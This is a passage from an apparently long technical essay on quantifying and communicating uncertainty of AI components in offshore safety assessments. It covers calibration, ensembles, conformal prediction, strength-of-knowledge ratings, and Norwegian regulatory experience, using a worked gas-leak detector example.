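where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. If the gas model's score for "leak" is 3 points above its score for "no leak", the leak gets a probability of 0.95. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the model divides everything between these two classes even if a broken detector produced the readings.

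A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs with 80 percent confidence are correct. Deep networks often fall short of this, according to *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026). To measure the mismatch, engineers group the outputs by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size. Suppose the gas model has 800 outputs with 99 percent confidence, of which 98 percent are correct, and 200 with 80 percent confidence, of which 60 percent are correct. The expected calibration error is

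0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, in which engineers choose the *T* that best fits held-out cases. With a *T* of 2, the leak above would get a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

A model can be well calibrated even when very little is known. If 1 percent of all readings come from leaks, a model that gives every reading a 1 percent chance of coming from a leak is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying leaks.

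A single probability also doesn't show how much it depends on the particular training data. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* illustrates this with simulated patients. When developers train a medical model on few patients, the plausible values for one person's risk often span the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

Training several models separately and comparing their outputs can expose this instability. An ensemble might be five copies of the gas model, each trained from different random starting values. For an ordinary leak, all five might give a probability above 0.9. For a leak in a storm, they might give 0.95, 0.70, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the models lack relevant training examples, whereas five outputs of 0.5 would suggest ambiguous readings. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes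 less computation, runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random.

Disagreement can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* cites a comparison on rotating-machinery faults in which ensembles often detected such inputs well. Another option is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows as inputs get further from the training data.

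The members of an ensemble learn from the same data, so they may make the same mistake. If all the training leaks happened in summer, five copies of the gas model could all treat a winter leak as nothing unusual. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also reports mixed evidence that ensembles are better calibrated than single models.

### Conformal prediction

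Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. For the gas model the set could be "leak", "no leak" or both. An engineer who wants the set to contain the truth at least 90 percent of the time would proceed like this:

1. Collect calibration cases with known answers that the model did not train on, for example 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
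3. Find the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here *n* is 99 and α, the permitted error rate, is 0.1, so it is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new case, include every answer with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a leak a probability of 0.4, the set contains both answers. If it gives 0.05, the set contains only "no leak". The guarantee is

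P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where *X* is the input, *Y* the true answer and *C*(*X*) the set. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works for any model, however poor, because a poor model simply produces larger sets.

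The 90 percent is an average over all cases, so it does not guarantee good coverage of rare, dangerous ones. Suppose leaks make up 100 of 10,000 cases. The sets could leave out the correct answer in all 100 leaks and still reach 90 percent coverage if they contained it in 9,000 of the other 9,900 cases, or 90.9 percent. A device that always answered "no leak" would be right in 99 percent of all cases.

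A similar problem occurs with real medical images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage was as promised, but it was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other condition, including melanoma. They also found that the method has little practical value with only two classes. Coverage of 90 percent could mean that 80 percent of the sets contain only the correct answer and 10 percent contain both answers, or that 90 percent contain both, which would not help an operator.

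### Coverage for leaks, and coverage in winter

An engineer can get a separate guarantee for leaks by calibrating on leaks alone. This takes at least 9 leaks for 90 percent coverage and 99 for 99 percent. With fewer, every set must include "leak" to keep the guarantee. The platform would take 90 years to produce nine real leaks, so the engineer would have to use test releases. The 40 July releases are enough for 90 percent coverage, but the guarantee would apply only to leaks that are exchangeable with them. A separate guarantee for each combination of season (summer or winter), wind (calm or windy) and detector state (working or failed) would need eight groups of leaks, or at least 72 releases. Mehrtens and colleagues note that this much data is hard to collect for rare conditions and might be better used to improve the model.

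*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tries to apply caution where the model is weak. In one experiment, 10 percent of the images came from a distorted set. Every method reached 90 percent coverage overall, but standard conformal prediction fell below that level on the images where the original model was least reliable. The audited versions had better coverage on those images without producing larger prediction sets on average.

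If conditions change in a known way, an engineer can use weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Suppose storms account for 2 of 100 calibration cases but 20 percent of winter cases. Each storm case then gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82. The cost is a smaller effective sample,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 265 ≈ 38

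so 100 cases are worth only about 38. The method also requires storms to have the same relation between readings and leaks as before, and it can do nothing if the calibration data contain no storms at all.

### Experiments under new conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the most thorough recent test on engineering data. It compares 12 methods on seven datasets. Each method had to predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, and give a range that would contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The researchers tuned the methods using only data from the original conditions, then tested them on familiar cases, on cases skewed towards new conditions, and on cases mostly or wholly outside the original conditions, such as older concrete or a power plant in hotter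 weather. The table gives average coverage, the share of true values that fell within the range, for five of the methods.

| Method | Familiar | Skewed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Quantile forest, based on decision trees | 93% | 92% | 55% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, where it gave a range | 96% | 95% | 88% |

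The last row looks much better than the others because, under new conditions, weighted conformal prediction gave no finite range for 85 percent of cases. For concrete, it gave finite ranges for only 3 percent of cases, and only 67 percent of those ranges contained the true value.

Methods based on decision trees repeat the value at the edge of their training data when a case lies beyond it. When Lawal and colleagues tested them on buildings with more glass than any in training, the tree methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as for the most glazed buildings in the training data. The true average was 25.4, and the methods' uncertainty ranges contained the true value in only 2 to 4 percent of cases. A Gaussian process can avoid such misses by giving very wide ranges. For a ship's gas turbine, one version's ranges covered every case but were twice as wide as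 the entire spread of the data.

In a dataset that resembles the platform's problem, an air-quality device with metal-oxide gas sensors stood beside an accurate analyser on an Italian road. Using data from before December, the models learned to estimate carbon monoxide from the sensors' responses. On held-out data from those earlier months, the ranges from four methods contained the true value 93 to 97 percent of the time. From December to March, the monthly figures were 69 to 74 percent for the Gaussian process, 77 to 84 percent for the ensemble and 86 to 93 percent for a conformal method. Cold weather and ageing sensors had changed how the sensors' responses related to carbon monoxide. A simple check for extreme readings would have given little warning, because on any single measurement at most 1.6 percent of the later data lay outside the range of the earlier data.

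The drop was much larger in a medical test. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise kidney disease in patients from a hospital in India and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Calibration error rose from at most 0.022 to between 0.68 and 0.76. Conformal coverage fell from between 80 and 98 percent to between 21 and 25 percent, against a target of 90 percent. One model gave every Boston patient the same answer and was right for 23.7 percent of them, which was exactly the share who were ill. The test was severe because 7 of the 24 inputs were missing and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India, but the models' confidence figures did not reflect the missing information.

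Correcting a model's confidence with data from the original conditions doesn't seem to make it reliable when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, applied temperature scaling using clear images, and the calibration error under heavy cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat, and adding a Gaussian process roughly halved the models' overconfidence.

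Recalibrating with data from the new conditions can restore a conformal guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue images from three clinics and found that the guarantee failed at two other clinics. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from those clinics restored it. For the gas model, the equivalent would be data from a set of winter releases.

### Uncertainty given the data and the model

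These results support an argument from risk science. *Artificial intelligence for risk analysis* (Stødle, Flage and colleagues, 2025), which Aven co-wrote, divides the work of describing a risk into characterising the consequences, characterising the uncertainty and managing knowledge. These tasks correspond roughly to C′, Q and K in Aven's risk description. A model's confidence can contribute to Q, the measure of uncertainty, but it depends on the training data, the labels and the type of model. These are part of K, the background knowledge, and the calculation takes them as given. More computation on July data, like further test releases in July, can't show whether the readings mean the same in January.

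A statistician could include several types of model in the calculation, so that the choice of model also counts as uncertain. This would help when the data favour one type over another. But Lawal and colleagues found that improvements measured on the original data didn't predict improvements under new conditions. Using the original data to choose a different mathematical form for the Gaussian process changed coverage under new conditions by up to 47 percentage points, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. They conclude that assurance beyond the data has to come from physical laws, measurements in the new conditions or a decision not to predict.

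That is close to what Stødle's group would want, although Lawal and colleagues reached it through experiments. *Argument-based assessment of predictive uncertainty of data-driven environmental models* (2020) also uses a written argument, rather than a purely numerical estimate, to judge a model's uncertainty. For the gas model, such an argument could explain why cold should or shouldn't change the detectors' response.

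### Using the estimate to trigger a fallback

Engineers may still want the estimates, because an ensemble can show whether the readings at 3 a.m. are unusual, which a rating of knowledge made before installation can't. An estimate can be inaccurate and still serve this purpose if it tends to be higher when the model is wrong. The ensemble in Lawal and colleagues' experiment did fairly well at this. Its ranges were too narrow under new conditions, but they were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. For standard conformal prediction, which gave ranges of constant width, the correlation was about zero.

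Suppose an uncertainty alert appears for 60 percent of the leaks that the gas model would otherwise miss, and that the operator then checks the raw readings and finds 80 percent of those leaks. The share of leaks missed falls from 10 percent to

0.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.052

or about half. Four in every 100 leaks would still pass without either a warning or an alert, because the model is confidently wrong about them.

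The benefit also depends on how often the alert is false. If the readings look unusual 1 percent of the time, the alert will be on for about 88 hours a year, even though the platform has only one leak every ten years. An operator would soon learn to ignore it. An automatic response could be more dependable. While the alert is on, the shutdown could act when one detector passes the limit instead of two. This would cause more unnecessary stops, but if the model was confident and wrong, the shutdown would still work as well as it does now.

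Lawal and colleagues regard declining to answer as a legitimate safety response for a model, but point out that someone must then deal with the case. They suggest a cautious default, an extra safety margin, a human review or a new measurement, and recommend reporting how often the model declines.

Mehrtens and colleagues advise against using conformal sets to choose which outputs to trust. They prefer selective classification, in which engineers use calibration data to find a confidence threshold above which the model will, with high probability, reach a chosen accuracy. This guarantee also fails if conditions change. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) checks for that in a sensible way, by fixing both its ensemble and its policy for referring doubtful scans to a radiologist before testing them on an outside dataset.

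The company should therefore treat the alert as one more part of a barrier. For the event tree, it needs the probability that the alert appears when the model is wrong under the conditions of use, which it can get only from tests.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

An alert is easier to act on if the operator knows the reason for it. The operator would send a technician if the reason is "Detector 7 has given no signal for an hour", but would look more closely at the process if it is "no training data with this wind". In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) of DNV propose a way to generate such explanations. They used a Tsetlin machine, a type of model that learns short logical rules people can read.

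The data covered 250 companies, some of which went bankrupt. The ordinary model predicted bankruptcy if a company's competitiveness was negative, and was right for 98.4 percent of the companies. A probabilistic version made 100 slightly different predictions for each company, and the researchers called the result confident if at least 80 agreed. They then trained another Tsetlin machine to recognise the uncertain cases. It classed predictions as uncertain when competitiveness was average.

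| Result of the probabilistic version | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 78.4% |
| Not confident and right | 0% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.8% |
| Not confident and wrong | 20.8% |

Abeyrathna and Hafver's own figures suggest that it would be a mistake to send an expert only the 52 uncertain companies (20.8 percent), as they suggest. The ordinary model had classified all 52 correctly. Its four errors were companies of average competitiveness that went bankrupt, and the probabilistic version had marked none of them as uncertain. The explanation was more useful than the confidence figures, because an expert who reviewed all 56 companies of average competitiveness would see the four errors.

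The researchers also tried to show that an expert's answers could improve the model. They assumed that the expert would call every company of average competitiveness safe, and added 500 training examples labelled accordingly. Accuracy rose to nearly 99.5 percent, but making the same four errors among 750 examples would also give that figure. The bankruptcy data therefore don't show that experts make better decisions when a model's uncertainty is explained to them. The case for explaining uncertainty is still plausible, and researchers have begun to apply it to medical scans, as in *Explaining Uncertainty in Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Beyond Prediction Errors* (2025).

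### When the output goes into a risk assessment

An AI component can also affect safety by giving numbers to the people who assess it. In predictive maintenance, a model estimates when equipment will fail so a company can repair it in time. DNV's report for Havtil on the responsible use of AI includes an example for offshore drilling platforms.

Suppose the company uses such a model to justify inspecting its shutdown valves half as often. A stuck valve would then go unnoticed for about twice as long on average, and the chance that it is stuck when a leak occurs would rise from 9 to about 18 in 1,000. The model would have to detect at least half of these faults early to keep the risk where it was. If an assessor enters the old figure in the fault tree because the model seems confident, the figure will appear to rest on the valve's good record when it also depends on an untested assumption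 about the software.

A model can understate its uncertainty because of a simple mistake in handling the data. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, using models that predicted a range for each engine's remaining life from sensor readings. When the data used to calibrate the ranges included readings from engines the model had already trained on, the ranges became 10 to 30 percent narrower. Coverage, the share of cases in which the true remaining life fell within the range, dropped by up to 6 percentage points for new engines, and by up to 12 in the worst-covered band of remaining life. Readings from the same engine resemble each other, so the calibration cases were easier to predict than a new engine would be.

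Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret when accidents are rare. In *Using near misses, artificial intelligence, and machine learning to predict maritime incidents*, Madsen, Dillon and Morris (2025) used US Coast Guard records from 2007 to 2022 to identify waterways at significant risk of accidents. Their models' overall accuracy was between 92 and 99.9 percent. But if 1 percent of the cases involved a serious accident, a rule that never predicted one would be 99 percent accurate. The share of accidents that the models predicted would be more informative for a risk assessment.

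### Whether AI could do the whole assessment

General-purpose models can also write risk assessments. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, asked ChatGPT to identify ways six consumer products could fail and suggest precautions. Product safety professionals judged the results. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming than at other tasks, but some answers contained errors, and the advice was often too generic and occasionally outlandish.

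Stødle and colleagues think AI could be used much more in risk analysis, but conclude that neither the analysis nor the decision can be fully automated. One reason is their concern about whether AI represents uncertainty properly. The other is their view that decisions should be risk-informed rather than risk-based, meaning that decision-makers should weigh the risk assessment along with other considerations instead of basing the decision on it alone.

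The concern about uncertainty applies less to the models of late 2026 than to those Collier and colleagues tested. A current model can read a platform's drawings and maintenance logs, build an event tree, run the simulations and list its assumptions. It might well notice that the gas model and the shutdown share detectors, which a hurried human analyst could overlook. Neither the model nor a person can learn from July data how the gas model behaves in January. We can no longer rule out that AI could produce the whole analysis, but a company would need evidence of how often such analyses miss a serious scenario before relying on one.

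The argument about decisions doesn't depend on how capable the models are. In *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues describe the risk analyst Paté-Cornell's concern that an AI system's recommendations may not match the attitude to risk of the people affected. If the chance of shared failures is 10 percent, a system that minimises expected cost would advise against the $2 million detectors, because buying them lowers expected cost only when that chance is above 21 percent. The crew might reasonably want them anyway. A better model could estimate that chance more accurately, but someone responsible for the platform would still have to decide how much risk the crew should bear to save the money.

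## How reliably knowledge can be rated and what to decide when it is weak

Whoever decides how much risk the crew should bear will want to know how far to trust the assessment. A strength-of-knowledge rating could help, but different assessors might rate the same knowledge differently, and the company might do the same thing whatever the rating is.

### Whether two assessors would agree

The rating criteria leave a lot to judgement. One assessor might find it very reasonable to assume that the operator acts on every warning, because the platform has a clear procedure, while another might see that assumption as a strong simplification, because people learn to ignore false alarms. Even assessors who agree on every criterion can reach different overall ratings, depending on how they combine the criteria. The knowledge behind the gas model was rated weak under the strict rule, but just reached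 moderate when the same judgements were averaged using Bani-Mustafa's weights.

There is little published evidence on how often independent assessors give the same strength-of-knowledge rating. Most work on these ratings consists of criteria, worked examples and case studies. In a related task, where trained raters judged the quality of intelligence reports, individual raters agreed poorly, but averages over several raters were much more consistent.

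Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.4 between raters, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which may not be true of three engineers who work for the same company and have all overlooked the same conditions, such as winter weather.

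A simple percentage can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose two assessors each rate 90 of 100 AI components as weak and 10 as moderate. If they handed out these ratings at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Agreement on 82 components gives a kappa of 0, and agreement on 91 gives 0.5. Correcting for chance matters for AI because the strict rule labels nearly every new component weak. Assessors could agree almost every time and still not help a company tell a well-understood component from a poorly understood one.

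Researchers could test the ratings directly and fairly cheaply. They could prepare 30 assessment files, some for AI components and some for ordinary equipment, and plant a weakness in half of them, such as a season missing from the data or a shared detector. Twenty safety engineers from different companies would each rate every file independently, one criterion at a time, and repeat some of the ratings a few months later. The researchers could then see which criteria cause most of the disagreement and whether the engineers who gave low ratings had noticed the planted weakness.

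Agreement alone would not make the ratings accurate. In the 1950s, experts would probably have agreed that their knowledge of gas explosions was strong, but it was not. A more demanding study would use old assessments whose estimates can now be checked against later experience. If estimates based on knowledge rated weak were off by larger factors than those based on knowledge rated strong, a company would have good reason to take the ratings seriously.

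Assessors may find it easier to agree on specific questions, such as whether anyone tested the gas model in winter, than on whether the data are good. *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality*, by Lathrop, Dikmen and colleagues, describes a test of 76 questions, each about one aspect of a risk analysis's quality. However, few managers will read 76 answers, and the quality of an analysis differs from the strength of the knowledge behind it. A company could instead keep the three levels and define them for its own equipment. It might decide that data on a gas model count as strong only if they include releases from every season in which the crew will rely on the model.

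Aven and his colleagues wouldn't expect perfect agreement. A speaker in a recording from the University of Stavanger (2025) explains that a likelihood and the rating of the knowledge behind it are the analyst's judgements, so they are subjective or at best shared between people. On this view, the company can learn from a disagreement, for example when one assessor gives a lower rating because the model and the shutdown share detectors. But if one assessor is just more cautious, the rating depends on whom the company hired.

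### Whether a weak rating changes anything

Risk analysts seem to like ratings of knowledge strength. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects for risk characterization*, asked analysts which of several descriptions of a risk they preferred and which were most informative, trustworthy and justified. The highest-rated descriptions included uncertainty and judgements of knowledge strength as well as probability. Because the study measured the opinions of people who produce risk assessments, it does not show how the ratings affect the decisions of people who receive them.

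*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on how statements about the quality of evidence in public health messages affect people. Participants who were told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. A label of high quality made little difference compared with no label. If managers react in the same way, they will treat an unlabelled failure probability as if good evidence supported it, and most of the benefit of a rating scheme will come from identifying weak evidence. But a manager who has weeks to study a safety decision may react differently from a member of the public reading a short message.

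Norway's petroleum regulator changed the official definition of risk in 2015 to include uncertainty. For *An uncertain risk concept?* (2023), Standal, Holen and colleagues interviewed 12 risk professionals from four oil and gas companies about the effects. Some thought probability and consequence already covered uncertainty. Others added uncertainty as a third factor, for example to record how sure they were about a risk's place in a risk matrix, a grid of probability against consequence. The largest group leaned towards treating uncertainty as fundamental, and looked for it in the assumptions, methods and historical data behind an analysis. One person called the matter an "academic issue that doesn't concern me", and another said what counts as uncertain depends on who is in the room.

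Most of the 12 saw little change in how they carried out an analysis, but they could discuss its weaknesses more openly. They could cite the regulator's definition when they told managers about uncertainties, and were less likely to seem vague or indecisive. Several also said reports now describe assumptions more clearly, though one wasn't sure whether the definition was the cause.

These interviews are useful, but a contact in each company passed on the invitations, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. Standal and colleagues also leave open whether managers welcome the extra information or use it. Other researchers have interviewed people in the industry about the same change, including seven operational decision-makers for *Redefinition of Risk in Norwegian Petroleum* (2023). But interviews can't show what a company would have decided under the old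 definition.

An experiment could test whether knowledge ratings affect decisions. Researchers could give 300 managers the same description of the gas model, with an expected 0.00029 accidents a year and a limit of 0.0005. A randomly chosen third would see only these figures, another third would also see a strong rating, and the rest would also see a weak rating with the reasons for it. Each manager would then choose whether to install the model, pay for winter tests, buy separate detectors or reject the model. If the three groups chose alike, the ratings would be adding paperwork without changing decisions. If the managers who saw a weak rating rejected the model more often but were no more likely to pay for winter tests, the rating would be making them nervous without directing them to the problem.

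### Combining the rating with a limit on risk

A company can make sure a rating has consequences by deciding in advance what each level requires. In 2013, Aven proposed a rule for this that combines the rating with an acceptance criterion.

| Calculated risk | Strength of knowledge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Any | Unacceptable, so the company must reduce the risk |
| Below the limit by a small or moderate margin | Strong | Acceptable |
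| Below the limit by a small or moderate margin | Moderate or weak | Unacceptable, so the company must reduce the risk |
| Below the limit by a large margin | Strong or moderate | Acceptable |
| Below the limit by a large margin | Weak | The probability should carry little weight |

The gas model's expected 0.00029 accidents a year is a little over half the limit. Because the knowledge behind that figure is weak, the model falls in the third row, and the company must reduce the risk even though it is within the limit. Separate detectors for the shutdown would lower the figure to 0.0001, one-fifth of the limit. If the company considers that a large margin, the model moves to the last row, because the knowledge is still weak without any winter testing. The company then has to decide on grounds other than the calculation, such as whether the platform would remain safe if the model failed completely.

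Good results from winter releases should move the model up to the fourth row, where the risk is acceptable. Under the strict rating of knowledge, however, they never would, because nobody can predict which leaks a large neural network will miss. If a company combined Aven's rule with the strict rating, no amount of testing would let its calculated risk carry much weight. At some point the company would have to accept that thorough testing under the conditions of use can partly make up for a lack of understanding.

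The rule also doesn't specify how large the margin must be. In *A Framework for Multi-Hazards Risk Aggregation Considering Risk Model Maturity Levels*, Bani-Mustafa, Zeng and colleagues build on Aven's work and rate the maturity of a risk assessment from 1 to 5. The less mature the assessment, the further the calculated risk must lie below the limit. They would base the exact relation on how severe the consequences are.

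On the platform, the company might accept a calculated risk up to the full limit when knowledge is strong, half the limit when it is moderate and a tenth when it is weak. The improved figure of 0.0001 would pass with a moderate rating, for which the threshold is 0.00025, but fail with a weak one, for which it is 0.00005. Two assessors who disagreed by that one step would reach opposite decisions. A project team would also have a reason to rate its own knowledge one step higher, so someone outside the project should give the rating.

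Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also consider how to rate an assessment that combines several risks. In their nuclear example, the assessment of accidents that start inside the plant has a maturity of 3.7, and the assessment of external flooding has 2.7. They add the two risks and give the total the lower score. This is a sensible precaution if the poorly understood risk could be much larger than calculated. But if the flooding risk made up 1 percent of the total and could at most double, the plant would need a larger margin for all its risks because of a minor doubt about one.

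### Using the model while the knowledge is still weak

According to Lootz and colleagues, a core principle of risk management is to be cautious when uncertainty is great or the potential consequences are severe. Risk scientists call this the cautionary principle. A company can follow it and still use some components it doesn't fully understand, because there are many ways to use a component without relying on it.

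The company could begin with a trial in which the gas model runs on live data but the operator doesn't see its warnings. Engineers would soon learn how often it gives false warnings and whether its behaviour changes when technicians replace a detector. They would learn much less about missed leaks, since the chance of even one real leak during a year's trial is about 1 in 10. They would need test releases to find out how often the model misses a leak.

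Once the model is in service, the company could rely on its warnings only under certain conditions. It might use them in summer when all detectors are working, and at other times tell the operator to watch the raw readings. The model could still run in January, but the risk assessment would not count its warnings as reducing the risk. This requires a reliable way to tell when the conditions are met. It is easy to check the date or a detector's fault signal, but not whether the wind is "unusual".

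A barrier that doesn't depend on the model can reduce the amount of knowledge needed. Suppose the company fits separate detectors and also improves the shutdown until it fails in only 1 of every 200 leaks. Even if the model and the operator missed every leak, the accident frequency would be

0.1 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

which just meets the limit. The company would no longer have to show how many leaks the model catches. It would still have to show that the model doesn't make matters worse, for instance by making an operator so confident that there is no leak that the operator overrides the shutdown.

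Monitoring can then show whether the company was right to go ahead, if someone decides beforehand which results would end the trial. Suppose the crew makes 12 test releases each winter and stops relying on the model after three misses. If the model misses 1 leak in 10, the chance of stopping because of bad luck is 11 percent. If it misses 3 in 10, the chance of stopping is 75 percent. Stopping after two misses would raise these chances to 34 and 91 percent. A company that cares more about missed leaks than about an interrupted trial should choose the lower threshold.

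### When caution costs lives

Delaying approval of an AI component that is safer than the current arrangement allows accidents that the component would have prevented. For example, if a regulator had kept Waymo's cars off the streets until there were enough miles to compare death rates, and people had driven the same distance instead, there would have been about 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death.

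The head of a large oil company on the Norwegian shelf made a related argument in an interview that Lootz and colleagues cite. He said the biggest risk with AI is not using it, though he was talking about which companies would win and lose. He also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers, because an AI agent could handle thousands of rules, whereas programmers traditionally write one fixed rule for each barrier.

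On the platform, the cost of waiting depends on how well the crew would do without the model. Suppose the shutdown has its own detectors and fails in 1 of every 100 leaks, and that an operator without the model finds half of all leaks in time. The platform then has

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents per year

If the model reduces missed leaks to 1 in 10, the accident frequency falls to 0.0001 a year, and each year of delay in using it adds 0.0004 expected accidents. But if it misses 7 leaks in 10 in winter and the operator has stopped watching the raw readings, the winter frequency is equivalent to 0.0007 a year, which is worse than having no model.

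The company can compare the cost of a delay with the value of what it would learn. Over a six-month winter, a good model would prevent 0.0002 accidents and a bad one would cause 0.0001. If the company thinks it 70 percent likely that the model is good in winter, using it immediately prevents

0.7 × 0.0002 − 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00011 expected accidents per winter

If only one winter mattered, the company should switch the model on. But spending that winter on tests, and rejecting the model if it is bad, prevents 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00003 expected accidents in each later winter. The tests make up for the delay after about four winters, assuming that nobody would otherwise have noticed the problem. Testing first is therefore the better choice for a system that will run for 20 years, but not for one that the supplier will replace in two.

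The company may not have to choose, because it could show the warnings during the winter tests and have the operator keep checking the raw readings. However, people often check less than they are told to. Waymo's record supports gradual introduction more than immediate approval everywhere, because Waymo learned how safe its cars were by operating them in a few cities first. California's later ban applied to freeways, where the doubts were, and let the service continue on city streets.

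Langdalen warns that other effects may offset a safety measure's intended effect, and that a company may give the cautionary principle the wrong weight for a particular decision. If the platform's owner responded to doubts about the gas model by sending a technician to look for gas every hour, someone would have to enter the most dangerous area 24 times a day. An assessor should therefore include the precaution in the risk assessment.

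### Norway's experience

Norway has tried to make an entire industry take uncertainty seriously. The regulator changed the definition of risk in 2015, then published a memorandum on the new definition in 2016 and another on risk management in 2018. Its rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to AI without mentioning it. A company that uses a new solution must document that the solution is as safe as the accepted one.

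Before using new technology, a company must also set criteria for its development, testing and use that represent actual conditions of use. Gas releases in July alone would therefore not be enough to develop and test a gas model that the crew relies on all year. The regulation refers to a DNV procedure that sorts new technology by how uncertain it is, so unfamiliar components should get more attention than familiar ones.

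Lootz and colleagues describe what the regulator, Havtil, has found in audits since 2018 and in many meetings with suppliers and users of digital systems. Some developers and managers did not know that they had to qualify new technology before use. Many had come from other industries and knew little about major accidents offshore, and Havtil found no plans to teach them. Companies often left out safety delegates, who represent the workforce, and rarely involved specialists in human factors. When users did take part, they sometimes joined late in the project or concentrated on normal operations rather than on how the system would perform in an accident.

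The assessments usually covered one digital system and one person using it, while a real control room contains several people and many systems. Developers expected humans to step in if the AI failed, but few had assessed whether humans could do so. Many models were right in only 70, 80 or 90 percent of cases during testing. Few projects had plans to maintain a model as conditions changed.

Some suppliers also failed to tell buyers that a product used AI or that an update had changed it, and it could be unclear whether the supplier or the buyer would maintain the system. A tacit assumption in the gas model, such as that the software stays the same after testing, could therefore easily be false.

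Developers also disagreed with one another about language models that answer questions using a company's own documents. Some thought highly of them, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because an invented detail or a small change in wording could distort safety-critical information. Knowledge about such systems is therefore far from strong when judged by expert agreement.

The findings are good evidence that serious gaps exist, but they don't show how common those gaps are. They come from a regulator that chose which projects to examine, and Lootz and colleagues don't say what share of the projects had each problem. Lootz and colleagues also met AI developers who understood major accidents well and were keen to manage the risks.

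The risk professionals Standal interviewed had become more aware of uncertainty, while a different group, the developers Havtil met, kept overlooking it. Almost all of the professionals had worked in the field for more than ten years, and many for more than 30. Havtil saw little contact between AI developers and their companies' safety experts, and a new definition of risk can do little for a project if the people who know about it aren't involved.

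The absence of reported AI incidents makes the gaps harder to close. In other areas, Norwegian companies have used investigations to improve maintenance, procedures and emergency training. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a 2025 presentation for Havtil, Bergh has to use a hypothetical AI case. An AI system fails to recognise the combination of readings that indicates a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout, because its training data included too few unusual cases.

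Clear reporting criteria would be an easy way to strengthen knowledge. Companies could report every case in which an AI component missed a dangerous condition that another barrier caught, and every unannounced change the supplier made to the component's software. If 50 platforms used similar gas models and each averaged 0.1 leaks a year, together they would provide five leaks a year to learn from, while a single platform would average one every ten years.

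In May 2025, Havtil sent the industry a memorandum explaining how its regulations, including the requirements for managing risks and barriers, apply to AI. Lootz and colleagues say the concept of uncertainty has been especially helpful for starting useful conversations with AI developers. They are well placed to know, but they are judging their own agency's policy, and useful conversations don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

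### What other rules ask for

Lootz and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to classify the use of AI in the offshore industry as high-risk, because the Act covers critical infrastructure. Norway is not an EU member, but it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore need to check which date applies to their systems.

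The Act defines risk by probability and severity, but its requirements cover much of what Aven would call background knowledge. Training and test data must be representative and suit the setting of use. Providers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand, and tell users how accurate it is and which foreseeable conditions could reduce its accuracy. A supplier with only July data would have trouble meeting these requirements, even though the Act doesn't require anyone to rate the strength of knowledge.

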